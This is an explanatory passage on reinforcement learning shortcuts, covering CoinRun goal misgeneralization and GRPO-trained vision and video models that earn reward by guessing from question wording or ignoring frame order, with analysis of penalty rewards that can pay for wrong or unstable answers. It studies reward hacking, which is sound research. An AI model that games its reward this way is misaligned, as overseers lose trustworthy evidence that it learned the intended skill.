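The training methods discussed so far mostly show a model the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own actions or answers, each receives a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depends on the outcome, so the model can get it by any method that works during training.

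Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, a network that controls the game character, starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. During training, either the coin or its location had been enough to find the reward, and the agent had learned to use the location.

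The share of coins collected doesn't show this clearly, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean the standard agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in 2% of levels made the agent much less likely to ignore the coin, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find them elsewhere. More variety was needed in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, because agents kept relying on the usual corner until the cheese had appeared in quite a large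 region around it.

One reward can also produce two different shortcuts in the same system. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest near the final wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials.

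### When the reward depends only on the answer

Developers now often train language models and vision-language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and gives response *i* the advantage

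*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

When a response has a positive advantage, training makes all of it more likely, including the reasoning. A correct guess based on the wording of the question therefore gets the same credit as a correct answer based on the image. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) warns that such rewards can reinforce correct answers that a model reached from language alone.

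Guessing can even bring more reward than using the image if the model often misreads images. Suppose guessing from the question is right 70% of the time and using the image only 60%. GRPO then favours guessing, although learning to read the image properly might eventually bring more reward. Misreading is common. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to perception.

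Once guessing nearly always works, a model has little left to learn from, because every advantage is zero when all responses in a group earn the same reward. If a group has five responses, each right with probability *p*, the chance that it includes both right and wrong ones is 1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵. This is 94% when *p* is 0.5, 23% when it is 0.95 and 5% when it is 0.99. The effect resembles gradient starvation.

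### Training on grey rectangles

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the improvement from this training has to do with images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry questions with and without their diagrams, then tested every version of the model on new questions.

| Training condition | Accuracy with real diagrams | Accuracy with grey images |
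|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 10.9% |
| Text derived from the diagram | 34.6% | 11.4% |
| No image | 31.2% | 10.5% |
| Grey images | 30.0% | 10.4% |

Training on grey images produced about half of the gain that came from training on real diagrams. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it produced 78% of that gain. A better score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to see better.

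It is equally weak evidence that the model has learned to ignore images. All the trained models did badly without diagrams, including those that had seen none during this training. They had evidently learned something that helps only when there is a diagram, such as how to reason about the quantities in it. Learning to write answers in the expected format can't be the main explanation, because the proportions were similar on questions where the original model already gave a readable answer.

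Longer training can damage a model's perception while its score on geometry questions rises. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model on real diagrams for 400 steps, this time including the vision encoder. Its accuracy on geometry questions rose to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in another. They also gave the models a counterfactual test, which asks for the position of a named point that differs between two coordinate plots. The original model got both answers right for 45.5% of the pairs, and the trained models for about 41%. The damage isn't inevitable, since the larger model improved by 3.5 points on the same test after a shorter run with real diagrams.

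### Shuffling the frames during training

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) tried to observe a model as it learned to ignore its input. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on questions about videos and tested it repeatedly on 640 other five-option questions about the order of events. The model answered each question once with the video frames in order and once with the frames shuffled. Xu's visual-hacking score is the share of answers that stayed the same, and Xu interprets a high score as reliance on a shortcut.

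When the reward depended only on correctness and format, the score stayed at about 0.75–0.78 until step 16, then rose to 0.91 by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed produced almost the same curve. Xu then added a penalty for right answers that didn't change after shuffling:

*r* = 0.9*a* + 0.1*f* − λ*h*.

Here *a* is 1 if the answer is right, *f* is 1 if the format is right, and *h* is 1 if the answer is right and shuffling leaves it unchanged. With a penalty strength λ of 1, the score rose to about 0.89, then settled at 0.67. With λ at 2, it settled at 0.48.

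To test whether timing matters, Xu took snapshots from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with λ at 1. The snapshot from before the rise ended at 0.60. The one from during the rise fell only to about 0.74–0.78, and the one from after it stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that intervention has a critical window, much like the critical periods in supervised training.

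Xu's other results don't fit this conclusion well. The run with λ at 1 from the beginning also received the penalty before the rise, yet its score climbed to 0.89. It then fell to 0.67 within 150 steps, so enough training with the penalty could reverse the rise. The late snapshot also started about 0.15 higher than the early one, which accounts for part of the final difference. Xu ran each penalised condition only once, on a single model, and describes the work as a case study.

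### Does an unchanged answer mean the model isn't watching?

A model will give the same answer for the original and shuffled versions if it ignores the video, or if it examines every frame but doesn't need their order. For example, if one frame shows a child with a balloon and another shows the child crying over the popped balloon, the order of events is clear however the frames are arranged. Shuffling also doesn't change what happened in the original video, so the original answer may still be right.

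In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) point out that objects in video frames can reveal the frames' order and that some questions don't depend on it. They compared accuracy on ordered and shuffled frames for four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after various kinds of training. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Frame order evidently gave little consistent advantage on these tests, even to models not yet trained with verifiable rewards.

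Xu describes the starting score of 0.75–0.78 as genuine sensitivity to the shuffling, but at that score, shuffling already left about three quarters of the answers unchanged. The score could have risen later because the model stopped using frame order, or because it got better at finding the answer from the contents of the frames and so answered correctly more often with both the original and the shuffled video. Xu reports accuracy only for the plateaus and doesn't test the model without the video, so the results can't distinguish these explanations.

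A model's accuracy without the video can rise for reasons other than learning to guess from the question. After Sadhu and Cooper trained Qwen3-VL-8B on simulated collisions, its accuracy without any frames rose from 17.1% to 27.6%. Its accuracy with frames rose from 37.1% to 41.9%, an increase that may be due to chance. The model may have learned to guess from the question, or it may just have learned to name an option when it can't see the video, since random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Sadhu and Cooper list answer format as a possible cause.

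### What the penalty pays for

Xu's accuracy figures are more informative about the penalty. Accuracy was 0.82 without it, 0.61 with λ at 1 and 0.55 with λ at 2. Xu also gives the share of answers that were right and unchanged, so readers can calculate the other combinations.

| Penalty strength λ | Right, unchanged | Right, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
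| 1 | 47% | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 38% | 17% | 10% | 35% |

The stronger penalty raised the share of right answers that depended on frame order by 13 points, which may reflect better use of the video. But it also raised the share of wrong answers by 27 points. Xu argues that the penalty removed accuracy inflated by the shortcut and left answers based on the video. That would be plausible if the lost answers had been lucky guesses, but the model may equally have reached them by using frames whose order didn't matter.

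The reward itself gives the model a reason to answer wrongly. For a response in the correct format, it works out as follows.

| Answer to the ordered video | Answer to the shuffled video | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Any | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When λ exceeds 0.9, a model earns more reward for a wrong answer than for a correct answer that it also gives when the frames are shuffled. If a question can be answered from the frames in any order, a model that processes them carefully and answers correctly both times therefore gets the lowest reward in the table. It could earn the full reward by detecting the shuffled frames and changing its answer, but that wouldn't improve its understanding of the order of events.

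Unreliable answers can also pay. Suppose a model can't tell the two versions apart and gives the right answer with probability *q* each time, independently. Its expected reward is

0.1 + 0.9*q* − λ*q*².

With λ at 1, a model that is always right gets 0, while one that is right 45% of the time gets about 0.30, the maximum for this strategy. Xu's test uses the model's most likely answer, so randomness alone wouldn't lower the score. But a model that is almost undecided between two options may switch after any small change to its input. A lower score could therefore result from better viewing, detection of the shuffling or less stable answers.

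Other rewards for using frame order avoid rewarding wrong answers, but have different weaknesses. *Video-R1* (2025) compares a model's accuracy on ordered and shuffled frames, and adds a bonus to correct answers if accuracy is higher on the ordered frames. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which equal accuracy is enough to earn the bonus. A model that ignores frame order and is always right would then receive the bonus every time.

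*Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (2026) instead subtracts the reward for an answer to the shuffled video from the reward for the answer to the ordered one. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on which answer the model samples for the ordered video, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one to the same question. But by a standard result in reinforcement learning, subtracting such an amount doesn't change the average update. The subtraction alone therefore adds no pressure to use the order, and any such pressure would have to come from other details of the training.

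### Rewarding dependence on the image

Similar methods exist for still images. Wang and colleagues add a term to GRPO that increases when masking the image changes the model's predictions. They cover about 60% of the image patches and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

*D* = Σ *p*(response | image) · log[*p*(response | image) / *p*(response | masked image)].

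Training maximises the usual objective plus γ*D*, where γ is a small weight. *D* doesn't depend on which answer is right, so only the ordinary reward for correctness pushes the model towards the right answer. For example, suppose a model chooses between two options and assigns each 50% probability when the image is masked. If it assigns one of them 90% with the image, *D* is about 0.37, whether or not that option is right.

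With this term, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 58.8% to 61.7% across nine test sets. Accuracy rose more on the four sets that depend most on the image, from 54.1% to 59.4%, but about three quarters of that gain came from a single counting task. The researchers also found 30.5% fewer perception errors, which suggests that the model read some images better.

Too much weight on the term makes the model collapse. When the researchers doubled the weight, γ, from 0.02 to 0.04 in a smaller model, its accuracy dropped to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO. A larger model collapsed in the same way, and its reasoning contained words unrelated to the question. To prevent this, the researchers penalise uncertainty in the model's predictions both with and without the mask. They also advise against blacking out the whole image, because this rewards a model for reacting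 to an image regardless of its content.

*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar masking term and adds a noise term, which discourages the model from changing its predictions when the image contains only a little noise. Together, the two terms raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on ten mathematical and medical benchmarks from 65.4% to 69.7%. The masking term alone reached 68.1%, and the noise term alone reached 67.0%, even though it only trains the model to change its predictions less. Higher accuracy after such training therefore doesn't prove that the model depends more on the image.

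Gao and colleagues base their case for the method on tests without images. A model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 62.0% on the mathematical benchmarks with images and 58.3% without them. Like the mirage study, this mainly shows how much a model can answer without the images. Their results also conflict with those of Ye and colleagues. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions that both groups used, Gao and colleagues' GRPO model scored 40.2% with diagrams and 34.1% without them. Ye and colleagues' model, trained on real diagrams, scored 41.3% with them and only 10.4% without. The models differed in size and training data, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap.

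There is no clear evidence that either method raised both accuracy and counterfactual sensitivity. Gao and colleagues report no test of their own model without images, so it is unknown whether their method fixed the problem they describe. Wang and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy and their analysis of errors, which are less direct evidence than a counterfactual test would be.

Some newer methods tie the reward more closely to correct answers. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scales the reward for a right answer by how much more the real image supports the reference answer than a blank image does. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) masks the part of the image that contains the evidence and finds the words in the response whose predictions change. It then rewards right answers if the model attends more to the image at those words than at other words. This should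 reduce the incentive to react to irrelevant details, though attention is an imperfect sign that the model is using the image.

### Making the reward depend on looking

Ye and colleagues kept the ordinary reward for correctness and format, but changed the questions so that guessing would rarely earn it. They generated plots with 8 or 12 labelled points and asked, for example, for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point. Every plot had a twin with the same question. In some twins the lowest point had moved sideways, and in others a different point was lowest. In a third kind, the picture changed but the answer didn't, so a model couldn't succeed by changing its answer whenever the picture changed. Without the image, the original model was right only 0.3% of the time.

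They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,880 such questions and tested it on new plots with 20 points. Its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, but dropped to zero when grey images replaced the test plots. Training for 30 steps with real plots raised accuracy to 74.0%, whereas 30 steps with grey images produced essentially no gain.

Here accuracy and counterfactual sensitivity did rise together. On 50 pairs of plots in which a different point became the target, the number of correct answers out of 100 rose from 43 to 88. The model therefore answered both plots correctly in at most 21 pairs before training and at least 38 afterwards, which it could not do in any pair by giving the same answer to both plots.

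The researchers kept the vision encoder and the projector fixed, so the language model must have learned to make better use of activations it already received. The model also improved from 62% to 95% on questions that named the point, although the training questions never named it, and it improved on coordinate tasks the researchers built separately. All of these tasks involve finding and reading positions, so the results don't show that the model would get better at reading photographs or X-rays.

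In a final control, the researchers gave the model a shortcut by adding a caption that answered the training question. They kept the images, the reward and the amount of training the same, but the model's gain shrank by almost two thirds.
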